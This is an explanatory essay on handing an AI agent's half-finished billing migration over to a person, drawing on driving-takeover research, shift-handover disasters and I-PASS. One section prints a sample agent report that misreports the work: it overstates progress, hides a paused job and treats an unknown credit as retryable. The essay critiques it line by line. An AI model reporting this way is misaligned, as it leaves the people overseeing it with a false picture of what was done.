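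*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five parts for a handoff report, including the original goal in its exact words and clearly labelled suggestions. Both are worth adopting. The exact wording lets the person taking over notice if the agent misread the request.

| Proposal | What the receiver gets | What the billing receiver would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Xu | Conversation log, request, partial results, task state, reason for the stop | Deadlines, blockers, unknown outcomes |
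| Liang and colleagues | Reason, context, required input, options | Deadlines, completed effects, obligations |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Exact goal, progress and failures, reason, saved state, suggestions | Deadlines, blockers, old values |
| AWS | Task description, completed work, items from the agent's memory, reason | Deadlines, blockers, unknown outcomes |
| *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* | Task summaries, status, next action, blockers, policy constraints | Deadlines, unknown outcomes, old values |
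| Chen and colleagues | Obstacle, evidence, attempts, help needed, condition for resuming | Deadlines, completed effects, old values |

None of these lists includes deadlines, possibly because in several of the proposals the person answers a question or removes an obstacle and then the agent carries on. AWS's list is mainly for handoffs between agents. Someone who takes over the whole billing task also needs to know about the midnight deadline.

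Commercial customer service products mostly pass on the conversation. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) reports that Microsoft Copilot Studio transfers the history and relevant variables, Salesforce Agentforce keeps the whole email thread, and Intercom Fin can add an AI-generated summary. That may be enough when the work is a conversation, but the billing agent makes its most important changes in other systems.

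### The billing report in full

This specimen shortens the three provenance labels to "check", "record" and "agent". The capitals keep the headings visible in a plain-text email.

> BILLING MIGRATION: HANDOFF AT 17:35
>
> The agent stopped at 16:10, when a credit request timed out. It had finished 46 of 120 customers.
>
> BEFORE MIDNIGHT
>
> Restart the nightly renewal job, or tonight's renewals will not run. The agent paused the job, and it is still paused (check, 17:31). Before restarting it, settle customer 47's credit or leave that customer out of tonight's run. Owner: operations engineer on call, not yet confirmed.
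>
> DO NOT MOVE CUSTOMERS 52, 61, 77, 90 AND 104
>
> Finance has not approved these accounts (check, 17:32). Only the finance controller or her deputy can approve them. Send the controller the request. Until the accounts are approved, leave them on the old plan and do not email the customers.
>
> UNKNOWN: CUSTOMER 47'S CREDIT, €18.40
>
> The agent sent the request at 16:09:30 and got no reply (record). No credit is visible (check, 17:30). Do not issue it again until the billing team confirms what happened to the first request. Query again at 18:30. The idempotency key expires at 16:09 tomorrow.
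>
> CURRENT STATE
>
> - Customers 1 to 46: on the new plan, one credit each (check, 17:28).
> - Customer 47: on the new plan, old subscription cancelled (check, 17:30).
> - Customers 48 to 120: on the old plan (check, 17:29).
>
> DONE, DO NOT REPEAT
>
> 47 new subscriptions, 47 cancellations, 46 credits, 46 emails (record, 16:10).
>
> STILL TO DO
>
> - Customer 47: confirmation email, once the credit is settled.
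> - The 68 untouched customers who need no approval: all four steps. No deadline was stated; ask the manager who requested the migration.
> - The five blocked customers: all four steps, after approval.
>
> AGENT'S SUGGESTIONS, NOT CHECKED
>
> "Move customers one at a time. The batch tool may drop special prices." (agent, 16:10)
>
> FULL RECORD
>
> Links: original request; all calls; old prices and subscription numbers for reversing the migration.

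At Brysbaert's average reading rate, this handoff report takes a little over a minute to read. The harness could produce everything except the suggestion from stored data and queries, so the report would look almost the same if the agent's process had died at 16:10. A person who wants to undo the agent's changes would rely mainly on the last link, because listing the old prices of 47 customers in the report would crowd out the other information.

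The report lists the owner of the renewal job as still unconfirmed, near the top. Omitting the field would make the report look tidier, but the receiver might then assume that someone in operations was already handling the job.

### A bad report on the same facts

An agent asked simply to summarise its progress could plausibly write this:

> The billing migration is going well and is about 40% complete. I migrated 47 customers, including subscriptions, cancellations, credits and confirmation emails. The last credit had a minor timeout and can be retried. The remaining 73 customers are ready, although a few may need finance approval. I also paused some background jobs to keep things safe. All systems are stable. The next steps are to retry the credit, continue from customer 48 and run a final check. I can continue if you'd like!

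| Wording | Fault | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| "going well" | Opens with reassurance instead of the midnight deadline, which appears nowhere | The renewals do not run |
| "migrated 47 customers" | Counts customer 47 as finished | The customer gets no email, and perhaps no credit |
| "can simply be retried" | Treats an unknown outcome as a failure | The customer gets two credits |
| "ready to go, although a few may need finance approval" | Turns a blocker into a caveat, and names neither the accounts nor the authority | Somebody moves all 73 |
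| "some background jobs" | Hides a temporary change, without the job's name or a duty to restart it | Nobody restarts the job |
| "All systems are stable" | Gives no source or time | The receiver skips the checks |
| "continue from customer 48" | Recommends an action without its limits, and ignores the option of unwinding | The receiver reaches customer 52 without stopping |
| No links | Leaves out the old prices and the action record | Unwinding starts with a search |

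Comparing the report with the action record would expose the error in the claim about 47 customers, because the record contains only 46 emails, but "going well" and "a few" are too vague to contradict. Fixed fields for the deadline and the blocked accounts would show the receiver both facts even if the agent's prose did not change.

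## Calling the person and allowing enough time to take over

Once the report is finished, somebody still has to see the alert, understand the situation and restart the renewal job before midnight. Researchers have measured in detail how long people need to take over from an automated car, because a driver may be reading or watching a film when the takeover request comes.

### The first response is only the start

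The driver has to notice the request, look up, understand the traffic, choose what to do, do it, and settle back into steady driving. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides this process into three stages. During orientation, drivers shift their attention but have not yet decided what to do. Initiation covers the decision and the first deliberate action, and execution lasts until the manoeuvre is complete.

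Researchers have mostly timed the earlier stages of a takeover. Of the 71 papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed, 30 measured the time until the driver switched off the automation and 25 the time until the first manoeuvre, but only three measured the time until a lane change was complete. The first manoeuvre also has no common definition. The threshold was a quarter of a degree of steering in one study and ten degrees in another.

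Drivers return their hands to the wheel quickly. In an experiment reported in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance* (Jarosch, Gold and colleagues), this took 1.33 seconds after texting on a mounted tablet and 1.78 seconds after texting on a handheld one. Drivers' first deliberate steering or braking takes longer, 2.72 seconds on average according to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019).

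Drivers take even longer to regain steady control. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined two simulator experiments and found that drivers' speed and steering took eight to ten seconds to settle after they took over. They also cite three studies in which drivers said "stable" once they felt fully in control, which took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average. In another experiment they cite, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of each minute outside their lane for over five minutes.

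None of these times measures how long a driver takes to understand the scene. Psychologists call this understanding situation awareness, which means perceiving what is there, grasping its significance and anticipating what will happen next. One study that Gruden and colleagues cite found that drivers had the best situation awareness when they got the request 16 to 30 seconds ahead, far longer than they need to touch the brake. In an earlier study by Gruden and colleagues, some drivers braked but did nothing else to prevent a collision. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of 34 studies, lists 23 factors that influence situation awareness, including the system's design and what the driver was doing beforehand.

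In the billing task, a reply of "on it" at 16:12 shows that someone has responded to the call, but that person may not yet know about customer 47.

### What speeds up or slows down the first response

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave them 520 average takeover times between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds. They analysed these in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a handheld device, which isolates the effect of one factor. Second, they correlated 18 study characteristics with the average times across all the studies, which uses far more data but can confuse the effects of factors that tend to occur together. Third, they built a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant and allowing for differences between studies.

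The table shows their main results. A plus sign means a slower response, and the model's changes are relative to a typical time of 2.15 seconds.

| Factor | Change within experiments | Correlation across studies | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time available, or less urgency | +1.35 s | 0.53 | +1.28 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | 0.30 | +0.56 s |
| Visual task | +0.29 s (hands free) | 0.13 | +0.20 s |
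| Sound in the alert | −1.41 s (against visual only) | 0.12 | −0.51 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not analysed | Not analysed |

The row for sound shows why more than one method was needed. Studies with a sound alert had slightly longer average takeover times, but in direct comparisons sound made drivers faster. This is probably because the studies with sound also tended to involve higher levels of automation. Vibration helped by the same amount as sound in direct comparisons, though each of these two results rests on five or fewer studies.

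Drivers given more time to take over took longer to do it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so, since a driver in no hurry can check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. They conclude that designers should give people enough time instead of pushing for the fastest response.

The effect of practice suggests that beginners need more time than the published averages. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions. In a later experiment, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant went through nine takeovers and was told to drop their other task at once. Someone who receives an agent's unfinished work may be taking over for the first time, while busy with something they don't want to drop.

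### Planning for slow responders

A time limit has to give slow people enough time to take over, so a designer can't base it on the average response. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times tend to vary more between people in conditions where the average time is longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

Two of the cited experiments show how much the variation in takeover times matters. When drivers had to brake for an obvious red stop sign, they took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. With a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. A designer who allowed two standard deviations above the mean would add about half a second to the mean in the first case and 18.6 seconds in the second. Even that could be too short for some drivers, because takeover times have a long tail on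 the slow side.

The averages also leave out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't establish a safe time limit, partly because accidents may come from rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. A poor alert can also cause extreme delays. Jarosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers busy with a visual task sometimes missed a purely visual request, and the time within which 95% of drivers responded rose from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds. Jarosch and colleagues recommend a signal that reaches more than one sense.

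A company can measure how long its own staff take to respond if the harness logs when it sent each alert, when somebody answered and when that person first acted. Suppose colleagues usually answer within five minutes, but one in twenty takes more than an hour. A plan that assumes somebody will have answered after ten minutes will work on most evenings but fail when, for example, that person is on a train.

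### How much time is enough

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They call the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit the time budget, and split it into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is extra time for handling the situation well and for errors in the estimate. Across ten studies that had recommended a time budget, the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds. The first response therefore took less than a third of the total time drivers needed.

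Drivers who are given more time to take over tend to do so more slowly but better. In one experiment in the driving review by Liang and colleagues, drivers responded after 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds and after 2.89 seconds when they had seven, and the researchers still recommended at least seven. The benefit eventually levels off, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that the relationship is an inverted U, with the best outcomes at intermediate times, and propose to test this. In the review's examples, researchers recommended between 5 and 15 seconds, partly because their studies used different situations and measures of success.

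### Does it help to give a reason?

The evidence from driving is mixed and mostly indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover requests indicating where the hazard was did not shorten the average takeover time, though they note that such requests could still improve the quality of the response. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment in which a recommended steering direction reduced reaction time and mental workload. In another experiment, a more assertive request produced faster reactions but did not otherwise affect performance or stress. Vibration patterns that carried a meaning generally didn't help and could add to the driver's mental load.

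*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites earlier demonstrations that information about the risk can help. It also varies the format of the takeover request, using a buzzer with the text "Please take over" as the basic version. Information about the risk comes closest to explaining why the automation needed the driver. The other experiments told drivers where to look or what to do.

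A reason should matter more to the receiver of a billing task than to a driver, who can look up and see the roadworks. A short alert could supply what the view through a windscreen would:

> Tonight's billing renewals will not run unless somebody restarts the renewal job before midnight. The migration agent paused the job and stopped at 16:10. Customer 47 should stay out of the run until the billing team settles a missing credit. Please confirm that you are taking this on.

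The text starts with the deadline and the consequence of missing it because urgency made drivers respond faster, and here the receiver has no other way to learn that the matter is urgent. The details of the other 119 customers can be left for the report.

### A worked design from car regulation

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies a complete procedure for calling a driver and responding if the driver doesn't answer. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. The first version took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

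The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand. When the system detects an unexpected problem, such as missing lane markings, it must issue the demand immediately. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond.

A demand then proceeds like this:

1. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both, and switches off any film or game on its built-in displays. It keeps driving.
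2. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the warning stronger and adds a physical signal, such as a vibration, if the car is moving.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, a controlled stop, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.
4. The car brakes at no more than 4 m/s² in most circumstances, turns on its hazard lights and stops in the least dangerous place it can reach.
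5. The system switches itself off. The car can't move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the automation until the next engine start.

The arithmetic for a planned exit is simple. A car at 130 km/h travels 36.1 metres a second. If it keeps that speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another nine seconds to stop:

10 + 36.1 ÷ 4 ≈ 19 seconds

The demand therefore has to start at least 19 seconds, or about 520 metres, before the exit. The designer works back from the event, assuming that nobody will answer.

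The regulation also requires the system to check that the driver is available before they have to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. During a demand, taking hold of the wheel switches off the automation only if the car also detects that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze.

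Finally, the regulation requires the car to have a system that stores actions and events, so that people can determine how the automation and the driver interacted. A driver can't activate the automation unless the storage works. The harness should keep similar records of the agent's calls for help. If the renewals don't run, the company will want to know whether the alert failed to arrive, somebody ignored it, or somebody answered it and then ran out of time.

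### What changes with a software agent

The 2.72 seconds is not a suitable time allowance for the billing task. A driver has seconds and reacts with well-practised movements, while the receiver has hours but must first learn the history of the run. The receiver's equivalent of getting both hands on the wheel may be finding a laptop and logging in to the scheduler, and they may find that their account has no access to it.

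The stages should still come in the same order as in driving, because nobody can act well on an alert before noticing and understanding it. The gap between responding and understanding could be much longer, since the receiver has to read and run queries. It also seems reasonable to expect that when takeover times are long on average, they vary widely, as they do in driving, but driving studies can't show how much they would vary when a person takes over from an AI agent.

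Drivers responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, so the company should tell the receiver before the run that a call may come. The regulation also requires the car to control equipment that helps the driver resume driving, such as the wipers and lights. The harness could likewise check the receiver's access to the billing system and the scheduler before the agent starts, while there is still time to fix a missing permission.

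### Stop first, or call while the work continues?

A Level 3 car keeps driving while it calls the driver because an unnecessary stop in traffic is dangerous. An agent often has no such reason to continue. A simple comparison shows when it should stop first. Let *T* be the time until a competent person takes over, *c* the expected harm per minute if the agent continues, *p* the cost per minute of staying stopped, and *S* the one-off cost of stopping. Stopping first is better when

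*S* + *pT* < *cT*

If continuing does more harm per minute than waiting, this means

*T* > *S* ÷ (*c* − *p*)

Suppose stopping costs €20, waiting costs €1 a minute and continuing risks €3 of damage a minute. The agent should then stop first if the person is likely to need more than ten minutes to take over. For a car, the stopping cost *S* is high and the takeover time *T* is a matter of seconds. For an agent that can stop between two customers, *S* is close to zero and *T* may be hours, so stopping first is usually better.

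Whether the agent can keep working after it calls also depends on the reason for the call. If it only needs finance to approve five accounts, it can keep moving the other 68 customers, since that does no harm. But if a credit times out, the fault may lie in the billing system, and carrying on with customer 48 may create a second unknown outcome, then a third. When somebody sees an agent doing damage, *c* is so large that they should stop it before calling anyone, just as a car may begin its controlled stop immediately after a severe failure.

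The harm from waiting can change over time. With the renewal job paused, waiting does almost no harm at 18:00 and a great deal at midnight. A safe stop should therefore remove the danger as well as halt the calls. If the harness had restarted the job soon after 16:10, with customer 47 excluded, there would have been no midnight deadline and the receiver could have read the report the next morning.

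### Working back from midnight

But suppose the company normally wants an engineer to decide which customers to leave out of a billing run, and lets the harness restart the job without customer 47 only if nobody has taken over in time. The harness can then work back from midnight to find when to call the engineer, as the car works back from its exit. The allowances below are invented, and a company should base its own on how long its slow responders take.

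| Step | Time allowed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Harness restarts the job without customer 47 and checks it | 15 minutes | 23:45 |
| Person settles the credit or excludes customer 47, then restarts the job | 30 minutes | 23:15 |
| Person logs in, reads the report and repeats the checks | 30 minutes | 22:45 |
| Third contact has a chance to answer | 15 minutes | 22:30 |
| Second contact has a chance to answer | 15 minutes | 22:15 |
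| First contact has a chance to answer | 15 minutes | 22:00 |

An alert has to go out by 22:00 to be useful. One sent at 23:30 might still reach somebody, but that person would have to act before understanding the situation, like the drivers who braked and did nothing else.

The harness should nevertheless send the first alert at 16:10, when people are probably still at work. It doesn't have to wait for the full report, because the action record already contains the paused job, its deadline and the unanswered credit request. If nobody responds, it can try the second contact at 16:25 and the on-call engineer at 16:40. By 17:35 nobody has confirmed, so the report lists the job's owner as "not yet confirmed".

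Someone who gets an early alert in the afternoon saying "before midnight" may put it off and forget. The driving research on early requests suggests a similar risk. The harness should repeat the alert at fixed times, for example at 17:00 before people leave and again at 20:00, and change the wording as the deadline approaches. It should continue until somebody takes responsibility, which requires more than opening the message.

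Three contacts are less protection than they seem. If each has a one-in-five chance of missing an alert and their absences are unrelated, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

But a failed chat service or a company party could keep all three from answering at once. Phoning as well as messaging helps when the chat service fails, and a contact in another office may help during a party.

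### If nobody answers

By 22:45 the harness has tried all three people in the final round. It should keep calling, but anyone who answers after that has less than the full hour. Someone who picks up at 23:20 should get the smaller task of restarting the job without customer 47 and leaving everything else until morning.

Both the caller and the person being called need to know when the fallback will begin. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car in which drivers could sleep at times. To request a takeover, the car raised the seat, then announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous for the last five, and then the car stopped. The billing alerts can likewise state that the harness will restart the job at 23:45. Otherwise, a person who logs in at 23:44 might work on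 the job at the same time as the harness.

At 23:45, the harness follows a fixed procedure:

1. It checks that the job is still paused and that nobody has started working on it.
2. It queries the billing system again to confirm that customer 47 is the only customer partway through the move.
3. It restarts the job without customer 47.
4. It confirms that the scheduler lists the job as active, with a run due at midnight.
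5. It adds customer 47's missed renewal to the list of obligations and tells all three contacts what it has done.

If the second check finds another half-moved customer, the harness should leave that customer out too and report the discovery. The migration should stay stopped until a person restarts the agent, as with a car after its minimum risk manoeuvre.

The harness might also fail before 23:45, so a small, separate program should store the deadline, the contact list and the restart command, and take over the calls if the harness stops sending it regular signals.

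The company has to approve the fallback before the run, because if the fallback is needed at 23:45, nobody will be available to approve it. Without that approval, the harness can only keep calling while the renewals fail to run. The harness can prevent this by refusing to let the agent pause the job unless the job has a restart deadline, a person who is available that evening and an approved fallback.

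## Transferring responsibility, with lessons from shift handover

A person who answers an alert isn't yet in charge of the work. On 23 March 2005, an operator at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a job that the night shift had left unfinished, without knowing how far it had got. An explosion that afternoon killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs what each shift knew.

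The job was to start up a unit in which a 52-metre tower split a flammable liquid, raffinate, into a lighter and a heavier product. The lead operator on the night shift filled the tower and the equipment connected to it, and the crew then shut the section down for the day shift to restart. The written procedure covered only one continuous startup, so it had no instructions for stopping halfway or for a second crew. The lead operator didn't use it, and he didn't record the steps he completed. He left shortly before 5:00, about an hour early, after briefly describing his work to his supervisor and to the operator at the main control board.

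The logbook entry for the next shift was one line: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the name of the unit, and packing equipment means filling it with liquid. (Elsewhere, the Board gives the wording as "Packed raff with raff".)

### What the day operator knew

The day board operator took over shortly after 6:00. He spoke to the night board operator, who had been running two other units and could tell him little beyond what was in the log. He concluded from the log entry that the liquid was only in the tower, but it was also in the pipes and heat exchangers. The day supervisor who knew the unit arrived more than an hour late and had no handover with anyone from the night shift.

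There were two more miscommunications that morning. The storage tanks seemed to be full, so shift directors left a meeting with the understanding that the startup would not go ahead, but nobody told the operators. Then the day board operator understood an instruction to mean that he should not send the heavy product to storage, while his colleagues outside thought it was about the light product. He closed the valve through which the heavy product left the tower. When the startup resumed at 9:51, liquid flowed into the tower and little or none flowed out.

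His display depended on a transmitter that measured only the lowest 2.7 metres of the tower.

| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| End of filling at night | 99% of the measuring range | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 48 m |

The operator believed the liquid level was falling, which he considered normal while the tower heated up. At 13:14 liquid spilled over the top into a pipe, and the safety valves opened. Minutes later the liquid shot out of a nearby stack, and at 13:20 the vapour exploded.

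A better log entry might not have prevented this. Supervisors knew the transmitter needed repair and had put it off until after the startup. A separate high-level alarm had failed to sound during the night, but nobody noticed, so nobody reported it. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. One operator was running three units, which took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even in normal operation. The experienced supervisor left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and nobody who knew the unit replaced him.

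The handover still mattered because a full account could have given the operator a reason to doubt the falling level reading. In his experience, the level dropped when the pumps started and filled the connected equipment, but the night shift had already filled that equipment.

Ticking off the steps in the procedure would have helped only if the ticks were accurate. Before the startup, a supervisor had initialled the alarm checks as complete although technicians had tested only some of the alarms. A trainee had signed off many tasks without knowing whether anyone had done them. A harness avoids this problem if it records a success only after the relevant system confirms it.

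Texas City also shows that a fresh check is only as good as the instrument behind it, so a receiver should compare measurements that don't depend on each other. At 10:10, the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day flowing into the tower and 4,100 flowing out. The outflow figure was wrong too, but even so the difference pointed to a tower that was filling fast:

20,000 − 4,100 = 15,900 barrels a day

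The two flows appeared on separate screens, and the system did not calculate the difference between them. In the billing task, the receiver could compare the credits listed in the billing system with the total in the company's accounts, if the company keeps those accounts in a separate program.

### A lost warning and a shared mistake

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded on 6 July 1988. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2005), a maintenance crew had removed a relief valve from a pump's discharge line and had not finished the job when their shift ended. The crew told the shift supervisor that nobody should use the pump, but the message did not reach the next shift. When the main pump failed, the operators started the one under repair, and gas condensate escaped where the valve should have been. AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history* reports that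 165 of the 226 people on board died, as did two rescuers.

Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found failings in both the handover and the permit system for maintenance work (The Press and Journal, *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*). Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also describes the handover as one of many factors in the disaster.

In the terms used for the billing task, Piper Alpha's operators never received a blocker. A company can guard against this by attaching the blocker to whatever it restricts, as well as writing it in the report. If the billing system allows holds on accounts, the harness could place one on each of the five customers awaiting approval. Somebody who hadn't read the report would then see the prohibition when they tried to move one of those customers. The holds are temporary changes, so the harness has to record them and somebody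 has to lift them later.

The shifts at the Buncefield fuel depot in England did talk to each other. Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators for major industrial hazards, lists the immediate causes as a stuck gauge and a safety switch that did not work. It adds that staff had little control over the flow in two of the site's three pipelines.

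*Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013) describes the handovers before the Buncefield accident. Supervisors met face to face for about ten minutes, without an agreed structure, and their log had no proper space for the busiest pipeline. On the night of the accident, everyone in the control room had the same mistaken picture of which pipeline was feeding which tank. Wilkinson, who had worked on the investigation, notes that one supervisor had handed over on the Saturday and later taken the work back. When the same people pass a job back and forth, or an agent resumes from its own summary, a mistake can survive several handovers because nobody looks at the work afresh.

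### How four control rooms hand over

*Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) is the fullest comparison of handovers in dangerous work. It draws on 422 hours of earlier observations at space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. The handovers typically took between one and fifteen minutes. Those at mission control took about ten minutes, the same as at Buncefield, so length alone is a poor measure of quality.

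Earlier research in mission control had identified seven costs of a poor handover. All of them could occur in the billing task:

| Cost to the incoming person | How it could happen in the billing task |
|---|---|
| A wrong or incomplete picture of the system | The receiver counts customer 47 as finished |
| Not knowing about important data or events | The receiver never learns that the renewal job is paused |
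| Being unprepared for the effects of earlier events | Customers reply to the 46 emails, and the receiver doesn't know what those promised |
| Failing to anticipate future events | The idempotency key for the credit expires before anyone uses it |
| Lacking knowledge needed for the work | The receiver uses the batch tool without knowing that it may drop special prices |
| Dropping or repeating work in progress | Customer 47 gets two credits, or no email |
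| Changing goals, priorities or plans without good reason | The receiver moves the five unapproved customers to finish the list |

Patterson and colleagues then looked for 21 strategies that might prevent such failures. They found 19 of them in at least one setting.

| Purpose | Strategies | Nearest equivalent in the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| A better briefing | Talk face to face, with questions; hear from others besides the person leaving; limit interruptions; let both sides raise topics; postpone other actions; include the outgoing team's view of possible changes of plan; read information back | Put questions to the model, and also to the manager who requested the migration |
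| A better and quicker briefing | Write a summary first; check the current status; keep topics in a fixed order; read recent history; review automatically logged changes; keep on-call staff informed; have the person who did the last shift give the briefing | The report, the action record and fresh queries |
| Access to information | Give the incoming person the best access to current data; pass on paperwork with handwritten notes | Working logins, and the agent's suspicions with their labels |
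| Clear responsibility | Transfer responsibility unambiguously; let others see who holds it | A recorded acceptance, with the receiver's name where colleagues will see it |
| Catching mistakes | Overhear other briefings; have the outgoing person watch the incoming person start work | A restated plan that finance and the billing team can read and correct |
| A safe moment | Delay the transfer during critical activity | Let calls in flight finish first |

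At Texas City, one person filled the tower and another gave the briefing. The billing agent did all the work itself, but it can't notice that the receiver looks puzzled, and it may no longer be running.

Questions during a handover can test for errors as well as fill gaps. In 16 handovers at mission control, observers counted 75 questions, eight of which tested for errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Someone who arrives fresh can spot a mistake that the outgoing person has stopped noticing. This benefit would be lost if the receiver only read and signed.

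Patterson and colleagues did not observe staff reading information back or covering topics in a fixed order in any of the four settings, though both are often recommended for handovers. This doesn't show that the practices are useless, because the observers had collected their notes for other purposes and the researchers did not measure whether any strategy worked. Staff in those settings also shared displays and had years of experience with the same system. A person taking over from an agent may have neither, which makes reading back more worthwhile.

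### Preparation, exchange and cross-checking

HSE divides handover into three elements. The outgoing staff prepare, both sides then exchange information, and the incoming staff cross-check it as they take responsibility. The exchange should be face to face, two-way, both spoken and written, and based on what the incoming staff need.

All three elements were weak at Texas City. The preparation was one line, the exchange was with somebody who had not done the work, and the cross-check relied on a faulty instrument. The harness's handoff report covers only preparation. Wilkinson and Lardner found that people in industry still underrate the preparation before the conversation and the checks after it, so companies could easily treat the report as the whole handover.

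They also list handovers that need extra care, including those after a long absence, between experienced and inexperienced staff, during a process upset, and in the middle of maintenance. A handoff from an agent will often resemble several of these. The person receiving the billing task may never have seen the migration, the agent stopped because of a fault, and the work is half finished. Wilkinson and Lardner allow up to half an hour for a handover on a 12-hour industrial shift, so a company shouldn't expect anyone to accept the billing task within two minutes of opening the report.

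HSE also advises companies to plan maintenance so that one shift can finish it if possible. Similarly, an agent's work can be divided into pieces that each end cleanly. The billing agent here completes all four steps for one customer before starting the next, so a stop leaves at most one customer partway through. If it instead created all 120 new subscriptions before cancelling the old ones, a stop could leave dozens of customers with two subscriptions each.

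### What I-PASS achieved in hospitals

I-PASS is the best-studied attempt to improve handovers with a fixed structure. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor sums up what the outgoing doctor said.

The main study took place in nine programmes that train doctors to treat children. Researchers compared error rates before and after the programmes adopted I-PASS. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review, reports these results:

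| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions studied | 5,516 | 5,224 | |
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |

A medical error here is a failure in the process of care, whether or not it harms anyone, while an adverse event is an actual harm. Three of the nine sites had no statistically significant fall in errors, and one site had more errors afterwards.

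The agency rates the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderately certain. The study designs alone would have earned a low rating, but the reviewers raised it partly because I-PASS has a good theoretical basis and similar measures have helped in fields such as air travel. Neither reason is a measurement of I-PASS's effect. Almost all the favourable evidence on patients' outcomes comes from the people who developed I-PASS, and neither of the two randomised trials found a significant effect on them. Those trials mostly measured outcomes such as deaths and length of stay, which preventing a few errors might not change.

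### Why the form can't take all the credit

The nine programmes did not simply hand out a form. They also introduced a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, a computer course, training for senior doctors, observers who gave feedback, and a campaign to change the hospital's culture. The fall of 5.7 errors per 100 admissions therefore has several possible sources:

5.7 = form + training + observation and feedback + campaign + unrelated changes

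The study measured only the overall improvement. If most of it came from the workshop, a hospital that copied the form alone would gain little. The parts may also depend on each other. For example, doctors may sum up a patient's case only when they know somebody is listening for the summary. Because the study compared two periods, the measured improvement also includes the effect of anything else that changed between them, such as staffing or the mix of patients. A control group of hospitals could have removed that effect. Separating the effects of the parts would require giving some hospitals the form without the rest.

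A German trial described in the same review came closer to testing a form by itself. Doctors in seven intensive care wards used a handover checklist on a tablet after only brief instructions. In the control periods, they used a tablet checklist about unimportant matters, such as insurance status, to rule out an effect from the tablet's novelty. Among 1,038 admissions, there was no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions to intensive care. Patients had better organ failure scores in their first 24 hours with the handover checklist. The checklist was not I-PASS, and the trial was a pilot, so it does not rule out a modest benefit.

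Software that fills in the form doesn't guarantee a good conversation either. Tufts, Damron and Flesher (2020), in *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, studied a children's unit where receivers had summed up 97% of handoffs after the original training. Eighteen months later, the unit introduced a program that listed each patient's details under the I-PASS headings and updated many of them automatically. Receivers then summed up only 25% of handoffs, and 37% after a one-hour refresher lecture. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have relied too much on the screen. But they did not measure the rate just before the unit introduced the program, so most of the decline may have happened earlier.

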